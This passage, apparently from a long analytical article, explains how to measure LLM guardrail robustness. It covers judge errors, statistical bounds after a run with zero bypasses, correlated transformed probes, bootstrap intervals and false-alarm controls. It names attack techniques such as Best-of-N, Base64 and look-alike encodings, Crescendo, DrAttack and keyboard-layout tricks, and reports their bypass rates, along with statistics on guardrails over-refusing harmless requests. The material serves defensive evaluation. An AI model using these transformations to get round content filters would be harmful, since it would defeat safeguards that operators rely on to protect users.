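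*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a reversal of this kind in real tests. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag harmless responses by mistake.

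By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but it also reports that the least harmful ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.

Four other judges did little better than chance when the researchers tested them on a balanced subset of these responses. This probably exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every response in the subset, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But errors on flagged responses matter, because those responses produce a reported success rate.

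Asking several judges to vote is not a reliable solution, because for some harmful behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and still disagreed with the human labels. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first one.

### Human review of every transformation

A judge can work well on one transformation and badly on another, so people need to read a sample of responses from each. A random sample from the whole run could contain very few responses from a small group of variants. With seven forms of each probe, reading 30 responses per form means reading 210 in total.

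The sample also has to include passes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate how many breaches its automatic judge missed, because people labelled only responses that the judge had flagged. Suppose a run of 1,000 paraphrases produces 50 reported breaches and 950 passes. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen passes and find two breaches, a rough estimate is that 4% of all the passes are missed breaches. That would be about 38, compared with the 50 that the judge reported.

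Reviewers need to see the original probe, the variant in readable form and the whole response. With only the response, they can't tell whether the model misunderstood the request or the transformation had already destroyed it. They should also record a cause for each pass they read, so the tester can report how many passes came from the guardrail under each transformation.

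## How much does a run without bypasses prove?

Suppose the tester runs the guardrail alone on the 280 prompts from the earlier example (40 probes in seven forms each), and it blocks them all. The observed bypass rate is 0%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A guardrail that lets through one variant in 500 would have a 57% chance of blocking all 280.

### The upper bound after zero bypasses

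If the true bypass rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that the guardrail blocks all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 280 tests, this gives about 1.1%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here it gives 3/280, also about 1.1%.

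The 1.1% bound means that if the true bypass rate were higher, fewer than one run in 20 would be clean. The chance that the true rate is below 1.1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the guardrail seemed before the test. Some software calculates a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so its upper bound for the same run is 1.3%.

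A single bypass would raise the one-sided bound on the bypass rate from 1.1% to 1.7%. A run with no bypasses and a run with one therefore support similar estimates of that rate, although the bypass also gives engineers a specific weakness to fix.

A tester needs a judge to count breaches, but not to record whether the guardrail blocked each prompt. When the tester counts breaches, what a clean run proves depends on the judge. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that the success rates from vulnerability scanners change with the evaluator. If the judge detects only half of all breaches, the bound on the true breach rate doubles to about 2.1%.

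### Seven forms of the same request

The 280 tests aren't independent, since they come from only 40 requests. If the seven forms of each request always succeed or fail together, the run contains only 40 separate results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%.

Most guardrails will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the results for two forms of the same probe. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other and 1 if they always match. With n tests and m forms per probe,

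effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would change from one sample to the next. Correlation between the forms multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, and dividing the sample size by the same factor would have an identical effect. For the 280 tests:

| Correlation (r) | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
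| 0 | 280 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 175 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

Even a weak correlation matters. But the tester can't tell from a clean run which row applies, because 280 identical results contain no information about r. The tester would have to estimate r from a run with bypasses, perhaps on an older version of the guardrail.

The formula is also approximate for a clean run and tends to be too cautious. Suppose the forms always agree for 20 of the probes and are independent for the other 20. The average correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives an effective sample of 70. But the run contains 20 + 140 = 160 independent results, so the bound should be 1.9% instead of 4.2%.

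A tester who doesn't know r can use the 7.2% figure, which holds whatever the correlation between the forms. It is an upper bound on the share of requests that would get through in at least one of the seven forms, and the bypass rate per test can't be higher than that share.

The bound still assumes that the probes are independent, which they may not be. In the original plan, eight plugins generated five probes each. If all five probes from a plugin always had the same result, the effective sample size would be eight and the bound would be 31%.

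### Causes that affect the whole run

A hidden cause can also link every result in a run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a risk estimate far too low. In its example, an agent has to complete two steps, and a hidden condition determines whether all its attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If the condition is favourable 10% of the time, a tester who starts afresh for every attempt will find that each step succeeds 10% of the time. A tester who then assumes the steps are independent will calculate a 1% chance of completing both in two attempts, but the actual chance is 10%.

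Something similar could happen with a guardrail that runs as a separate service. If the service is overloaded one day in 50 and lets everything through on those days, a tester who sends all 280 prompts in one afternoon will probably see no bypasses. All 280 results would count as a single check for that problem. Spreading the prompts over several weeks would give a better chance of finding it.

### Which requests the bound covers

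A bound on the bypass rate applies only to the population the tester sampled from. If a Promptfoo plugin generated the 40 probes, they are at best a random sample of what that plugin would generate. A run without bypasses then bounds the rate only for the plugin's requests, and real attackers may ask for different things.

The company could instead draw 40 requests at random from its logs of past attacks. This would make the bound more relevant to its own users, but the logs would leave out attacks nobody noticed. They would also be of little use for predicting how attackers would adapt to a new guardrail.

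Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out the same gap in their work on agents. Their bounds apply to a deployed agent only if its chance of success, at every point and after any history, is no higher than it was in the test. They call this the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address the related question of how likely the next session is to reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. A developer can fix known failures or plan for them, so the unseen ones matter most when deciding whether to release a system. They let the developer define what counts as new, for example any failure that none of the existing fixes would have prevented.

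The Good–Turing estimate is the classic way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It was originally used for problems such as predicting whether the next animal will belong to an unseen species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 280 sessions produced three kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance of a new kind would be 3/280, or 1.1%. After a run with no failures the estimate is zero, so it needs an upper bound to be useful.

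Li and colleagues' bound requires test tasks drawn at random from those the system will face after deployment, although they extend it to some cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution. The bound suits ordinary use better than deliberate attacks, because a developer can sample what users ask coding agents to do, but nobody can randomly sample what a determined attacker will invent.

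### Stopping after a clean run

The simple formula also assumes that the tester chose the number of tests in advance and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose the true bypass rate is 1.1% and a team draws 280 fresh, independent prompts every week. Each run has about a 5% chance of being clean. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one clean run is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the team releases the guardrail after its first clean run and reports only that run, the stated 95% confidence is wrong.

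Li and colleagues address this with an upper bound on the rate of new failures that stays valid however often the developer checks it. For each candidate rate, an imaginary gambler bets that the true rate is lower. The gambler wins a little money after each session without a new failure and loses money after each session with one. If the true rate were at least as high as the candidate rate, the gambler couldn't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence that the true rate is lower.

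The researchers tested this on records of real coding-agent sessions, where it gave a tighter bound than a Good–Turing bound they had corrected for repeated checks. But for a run of fixed length n without bypasses, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is the lowest bound that can offer 95% confidence, so a method that also lets testers check results throughout the run can't give a lower one.

### What the bound means for repeated attacks

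A bypass rate of 1.1% sounds low, but under the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who makes 100 of them would get at least one variant past the guardrail with probability

1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

The clean run doesn't rule this out. With 280 attempts, the same number as in the test, the figure rises to 95%. These figures are worst cases because the formula tends to overestimate, as it did for the system cards. The Beta-distribution method described earlier can't narrow the range because it would have no successes to fit.

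Some attacks need several steps to succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse a four-step task in which testers made ten attempts at each step and all 40 failed. They ask how many attempts an agent could make in deployment while its chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

The answer depends on whether the agent loses its progress when an attempt fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the test results cover up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only ten. Crescendo resembles the second case, because after a refusal it can return to the same point in the conversation. Finding no bypasses when testing each message in such an attack would therefore support a much weaker claim than the same results for an attacker who has to start again.

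### Six transformations as a sample

The bounds so far apply to new requests in the same seven forms, which are the original and six transformations. To draw conclusions about new transformations, the tester has to count transformations instead of prompts, which gives a sample of six.

Suppose the tester had drawn those six at random from all possible transformations, and call a transformation successful if it would have produced at least one bypass on the 40 probes. The upper bound on the share of successful transformations would be

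1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

If 39% of all transformations could get through, a run with six randomly chosen ones would still have about a 5% chance of showing no bypasses. The shortcut 3/n puts this upper bound at 50% because it works poorly for small samples. Adding probes without adding transformations would not lower the bound. The tester would need 29 randomly chosen transformations to bring it below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

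In practice, testers use the transformations their tool includes rather than a random sample. These tend to be easy to apply and well known, and guardrail developers may have trained on them. The true share of successful transformations could therefore be above 39%. The full set of possible transformations is also unclear, since people keep inventing new ones.

The six may also be too similar to count separately. If one rule blocked them all, as might happen with the 13 encodings discussed earlier, they would count as a single draw, and the bound would be 95%, which is almost uninformative.

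### The zero-width interval

Many tools print a confidence interval beside the success rate, and readers might expect it to show the uncertainty in a run without bypasses. *Configuring garak* describes garak's default method as a non-parametric bootstrap with 10,000 rounds. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the observed results as if they were the whole population.

The documentation for SciPy, a scientific computing library, describes the usual steps of the bootstrap. The program draws a random sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, so one result can appear several times. It calculates the rate for that sample, then repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest version, the interval covers the middle 95% of those rates.

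After a run without bypasses, every result is a zero, so all 10,000 bootstrap samples have a bypass rate of 0% and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval is the same for 30 tests as for 30,000, although the exact 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is 9.5% for 30 independent tests and 0.01% for 30,000.

garak's documentation doesn't mention a special rule for runs without hits, so the method it describes should produce this zero-width interval. The tool can adjust for a detector's known error rates, but the adjustment may not help. With the correction formula given earlier, an observed rate of zero becomes zero or negative, and a program that rounds negative rates up to zero would still report 0% to 0%.

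The documentation is also inconsistent about detectors whose error rates are unknown. *Reporting* describes an interval that assumes a perfect detector, while *Configuring garak* requires detector metrics, so such a detector would get no interval. garak's command-line reference lists only "bootstrap" and "none" as interval methods, so users who want the exact bound after a clean run have to calculate it themselves.

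Other software, such as a package by Marill and Friedman, generates a special bootstrap sample when the observed rate is 0% or 100%, so the interval no longer collapses to a point. The problem can arise at 100% in medicine, when a small study of a diagnostic test finds that it caught every patient with the disease.

A bootstrap can mislead even when there are breaches, because different forms of the same probe tend to succeed or fail together. In the earlier example, two probes each succeeded in all six transformed versions, for 12 breaches in 280 tests. Resampling individual tests gives an interval of about 2% to 7%, while resampling whole probes, each with all seven forms, gives roughly 0% to 11%. The second interval is more realistic because a new set of 40 probes might include no weak topics, or five. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) gives similar advice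 for repeated responses, recommending that evaluators run every input several times and then resample the inputs rather than the individual responses. Resampling whole probes doesn't help when a run has no breaches, because every resample would still contain only zeros.

### More responses, more probes or more transformations

Suppose the company can afford 1,400 tests instead of 280. It could send every prompt five times, write 200 probes instead of 40, or use 34 transformations instead of six. This table assumes that all 1,400 tests are clean and that results from the same probe have a correlation of 0.5:

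| Plan | Effective sample | Bound on bypass rate | Bound on successful transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 280 tests | 70 | 4.2% | 39% |
| Five runs of every prompt | 78 | 3.8% | 39% |
| 200 probes | 350 | 0.9% | 39% |
| 34 transformations | 78 | 3.8% | 8% |

The last column again assumes that the tester chose the transformations at random.

Repeating each prompt five times barely changes the bounds. With 40 probes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample cannot exceed 40/0.5 = 80, however many times the tester sends them. The gain may be smaller still, because results from two runs of one prompt are usually more alike than results from two different forms. An input guardrail that always gives the same answer to the same text would repeat its first 280 decisions.

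Repeated runs are more useful when the system's answers vary, as when an output guardrail checks a new response each time. They can then reveal prompts that only rarely succeed, which hit@k also measures. Treating the 1,400 results as independent would give a bound of 0.2%, which is far too low for a run based on 40 requests.

Adding probes lowers the bound on the bypass rate the most, provided the probes are really different. If a generator writes 200 requests by rewording the original 40, the effective sample may hardly grow. Adding transformations mainly provides evidence about other transformations. A company worried about unusual requests in familiar forms should add probes, and one worried about new disguises should add transformations from families it hasn't tested.

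### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Plain testing requires many attempts when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Showing that a bypass rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no bypasses, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls direct sampling highly inefficient for such rare failures, which can still matter when a system has many users.

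Liu and colleagues' method periodically moves more of the sampling budget to the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the failure, using the model's internal states as a guide. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks with both small and large models. Most customers couldn't use the method on a commercial chatbot, because they can't see the model's internal states.

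*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be the last of six stages, each reached one time in ten from the stage before. Estimating six probabilities of 10% takes far fewer samples than waiting for the full event to occur. The paper also proposes a score for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, since an underestimate can hide a real failure. The score stays finite even when an estimate is exactly zero.

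A guardrail tester could use part of this idea if the guardrail gives each prompt a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. A run without bypasses is less reassuring if many prompts scored just above the threshold than if nearly all scored far above it. To estimate the bypass rate from those scores, the tester would need some bypasses at a higher threshold, which would block fewer prompts.

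All these methods estimate how often a system fails on prompts from a given source. They can find a weakness that plain sampling would probably miss, but they can't test attacks that the source doesn't include.

### Wording the result

A vendor might describe the clean run as "at least 98.9% effective against jailbreaks". This treats all 280 tests as independent and extends the result to requests and transformations that the run didn't cover. If the 40 probes are a random sample from a known generator, the run supports a narrower sentence:

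> The test sent 40 generated requests once in each of seven fixed forms, and the guardrail blocked all 280 prompts. With 95% confidence, at most 7.2% of requests from the same generator would get past the guardrail in at least one of those forms.

The sentence uses the 7.2% bound because a run without bypasses can't show how strongly the results for the seven forms are related. The team would also need to report the generator, the six transformations, the guardrail's version and settings, and whether it planned the number of tests in advance. If the team picked the 40 requests by hand, the part after the semicolon has no statistical basis, and it should report only the count.

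## Does a higher block rate mean a better guardrail?

A guardrail that blocked every encoded message would pass all 520 encoding tests in the earlier example. It would also block a harmless question about opening hours in any of those encodings, but a test suite of only attacks would not show this.

A guardrail can also score well on a real benchmark while flagging harmless prompts. Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guardrails on XSafety, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. They used the F1 score, which gives no direct credit for correctly allowing a harmless prompt. The highest score, 96 out of 100, went to a guardrail that flagged every harmless prompt. None of the 31 guardrails that flagged fewer than 95% of the harmless prompts scored above 67.5.

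### Harmless requests in the same form

A benign control is a harmless request put through the same transformation as a probe. For the customer-service assistant, a tester could write 40 harmless requests, such as a question about the shop's own phone number, and send each in all seven forms, which adds 280 tests. The false-alarm rate for each form is the share of controls in that form that the guardrail blocks.

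Every transformation needs its own harmless controls, because a guardrail can handle plain questions well and still block anything in Base64. Many published tests have no such controls. NVIDIA's garak scan is one of them, so its 100% protection rates could come with any number of false alarms.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how much the controls can change a result. The researchers sent four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with some letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet. These are the shares that each model refused:

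| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused the harmless look-alike requests just as often as the harmful ones, so its refusals didn't depend on what the user was asking for. It seems the safest of the four models only when the harmful requests are counted alone. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama and far fewer harmless ones. The study measured refusals by models, but testing a guardrail only on attacks could mislead its owner in the same way.

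The look-alike requests also came with a sentence telling the model that the text was encoded. To separate the two effects, the researchers put that sentence in front of harmless requests in plain text. Llama refused 83% of them, up from 10%, while Qwen refused 12%, almost the same as before. For Llama, the sentence therefore caused most of the increase in refusals. A benign control should include any wording that accompanies the attack, and a second control that adds only that wording to plain text shows which part triggers the block.

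Controls can also reveal improvements that an attack suite misses. The researchers tested Tülu at three stages of its safety training. Between the first and last stages, its refusal rate fell from 79% to 48% on harmless look-alike requests and from 99% to 94% on harmful ones, the latter a change small enough to be due to chance. A team that tracked only the attacks would have seen no progress or a slight decline.

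This kind of control is rare. The researchers read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that reported how often transformed harmless prompts were wrongly flagged. In that paper, the rate reached 40% for one model. Two widely used benchmarks for excessive refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts but no encoded ones.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarms

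Oblakov and colleagues ran harmless requests through every transformation. On their Russian robustness set, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 500 of 3,599 transformed harmless requests (13.9%), compared with 69 of 4,234 untransformed ones (1.6%).

The two groups contain different requests, so the apparent increase of more than eight times is not a like-for-like comparison. The developers made the transformed requests from 450 harmless ones on topics close to the harmful ones, such as pharmacology, which is close to drugs. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of those 450 before any transformation and 13.9% of the transformed versions, an increase of about 2.6 times.

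This table puts the false alarms beside the miss rates given earlier:

| Form of the request | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Replaced symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
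| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |

The guardrail flagged more than three times as many harmless requests in all capitals as in their original form. Its apparent success against harmful requests in capitals therefore probably came partly from flagging capitals more readily in general.

The developers added to the training data in six further rounds and changed the training objective once, trying to reduce both kinds of error on transformed text. Reducing one kind repeatedly increased the other. On text transformed with the keyboard layout, for example, the final rebalancing cut false alarms from 35.8% to 26.2% but doubled the misses.

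A later round aimed at false alarms again reduced them on the keyboard layout, to 22.2%. False alarms also fell from 61% to 20% on a difficult version of OR-Bench, which is made up of harmless requests that look harmful. But misses on transformed harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the developers rejected the new version of the guardrail. A company with many customers and few attackers might have preferred it.

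All these versions had the same small size, so the experiments can't show whether a larger model would avoid the trade-off. Results from other guardrails suggest that a larger model may do better, but not always. On the same transformed requests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 5% of the harmless ones and missed 15% of the harmful ones, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rates in that comparison were both 13%. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B also took about ten times as long per request. Llama-Guard-4-12B, which is larger still, did worse than HiveTraceGuard-Pro on both counts, flagging 24% of the harmless requests and missing 16% of the harmful ones.

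### Low false-alarm rates

A low false-alarm rate can mislead as well, because a guardrail that allows everything has no false alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while GradSafe, which looks for unsafe patterns in a model's gradients, blocked three. The paper attributes GradSafe's low figure to more permissive rules rather than a better guardrail.

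That explanation doesn't fit every test. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, GradSafe had fewer false alarms than the input version of Llama Guard and also let through fewer attacks on Llama-3-8B, 64% compared with 70%. The highest false-alarm rate in the benchmark was 22.1%, for SelfDefend on OR-Bench. But false alarms were measured only on untransformed prompts, so the results can't show which guardrail would best handle harmless requests in unusual forms.

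Which of the two errors is more common can also change from one benchmark to another. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guardrail models, found that the ShieldGemma models flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-9B missed about two thirds of the harmful public prompts. A company therefore can't assume that a guardrail with a reputation for strictness will be strict with the company's own users.

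### Moving the threshold

If a guardrail blocks prompts by risk score, lowering the threshold can only block more of them, both harmful and harmless. A block rate therefore describes a guardrail at one setting, as in this invented comparison:

| | Harmful variants blocked | Harmless controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A, default threshold | 90% | 8% |
| Guardrail B, default threshold | 80% | 1% |
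| Guardrail B, lower threshold | 94% | 8% |

At the default settings, A has the higher block rate. Once both guardrails produce the same share of false alarms, B blocks more attacks.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, report a dramatic effect from changing the threshold. Their guardrail converts a prompt into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier turns those into a risk score between 0 and 1. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of 60 prompts from the request-splitting attack DrAttack. At 0.03 it caught all 60:

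| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 100% |

The paper reports no false alarms among 2,000 harmless samples at the lower threshold of 0.03, because none of them scored above 0.027. If we take this result at face value, lowering the threshold had no downside.

But the 2,000 samples were ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, and the paper doesn't mention transforming them, so they show how the guardrail treats ordinary text. The study lacks a control set of harmless requests in DrAttack's format. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts with certain features, such as a research or educational framing, but acknowledge that legitimate prompts may share them. Students and researchers would then face the stricter threshold most often, and the study doesn't measure how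 often it would block their requests.

The choice of 0.03 is a separate problem. Ahmed and colleagues chose it by trying a range of thresholds and counting how many DrAttack prompts each one caught, apparently using the same 60 prompts. If any gap separates the attack scores from the harmless scores, a threshold chosen this way will fall inside it and look perfect. A fairer test would fix the threshold before applying it to new attacks and controls.

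The figures also conflict with one another. In the main test, at a threshold of 0.25, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2%, so nearly 5% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. If that test used the 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts the paper describes, there were about 124 false alarms, and a lower threshold would still have flagged them. The paper also reports that most DrAttack scores were between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below some of the harmless scores and too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. It also reports taking 15,000 samples from AlpacaEval, which contains 805 instructions according to Wang and colleagues.

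The study still illustrates how much a threshold can matter, but its claim of full detection without false alarms needs an independent check. There may be no good threshold for some attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that some of their successful inputs were hard to flag without causing more false alarms.

### Refusing unusual formats

Some companies may be happy to block every unusual format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* mentions the argument that refusing text with look-alike letters may be correct because few legitimate users send it, but takes no position. The argument is reasonable for some deployments, such as a shop's, where customers have little reason to write in Base64 and can resend a message in plain text if asked.

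The cost depends on how often legitimate users send the format:

harmless requests refused = harmless requests × share in that format × false-alarm rate for the format

Suppose a shop and a company that runs a coding assistant each receive 10,000 harmless messages a day and block all Base64, which makes the false-alarm rate for that format 100%. If one in 10,000 of the shop's harmless messages contains Base64, the shop blocks one harmless message a day. If 2% of the other company's do, it blocks 200. Both guardrails would score perfectly on a suite of Base64 attacks.

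The same calculation applies to a guardrail that blocks only some of the messages in a format. If 1% of harmless Russian messages were in the wrong keyboard layout, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rate of 26.2% would mean about 26 refusals in every 10,000 harmless messages. If 10% were, it would mean 262. These figures may be too high for ordinary traffic, since the 26.2% comes from requests on sensitive topics. Oblakov and colleagues don't report how often people type this way, so a company would need to count such messages in its own logs.

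An average false alarm rate can also hide how unevenly false alarms affect users. A Russian speaker without a Russian keyboard may type every message in Latin letters and trigger them repeatedly, while most users never see one. Bengali may be an unusual format to an English-speaking tester, but a guardrail that blocks it makes the service unusable for a customer who speaks only Bengali.

The share of unusual text also depends on where the guardrail sits. E-mail software commonly encodes attachments in Base64, so a guardrail that checks raw messages from a mailbox could encounter it constantly, even if users never type it. Attackers can exploit a strict rule too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make a guarded system refuse ordinary requests. For example, a stranger could e-mail a line of encoded text, and the assistant might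 then refuse to summarise the whole inbox.

A guardrail can sometimes avoid the choice by decoding the message and checking what it says. Reflex-Guard does this with Base64, and it caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts in its test, compared with 7% without decoding. In principle, it could also let through an encoded question about opening hours, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report testing it on harmless Base64. They should, because the detection rule printed in the paper treats any four letters or digits in a row as possible Base64, including ordinary words such as "shop".
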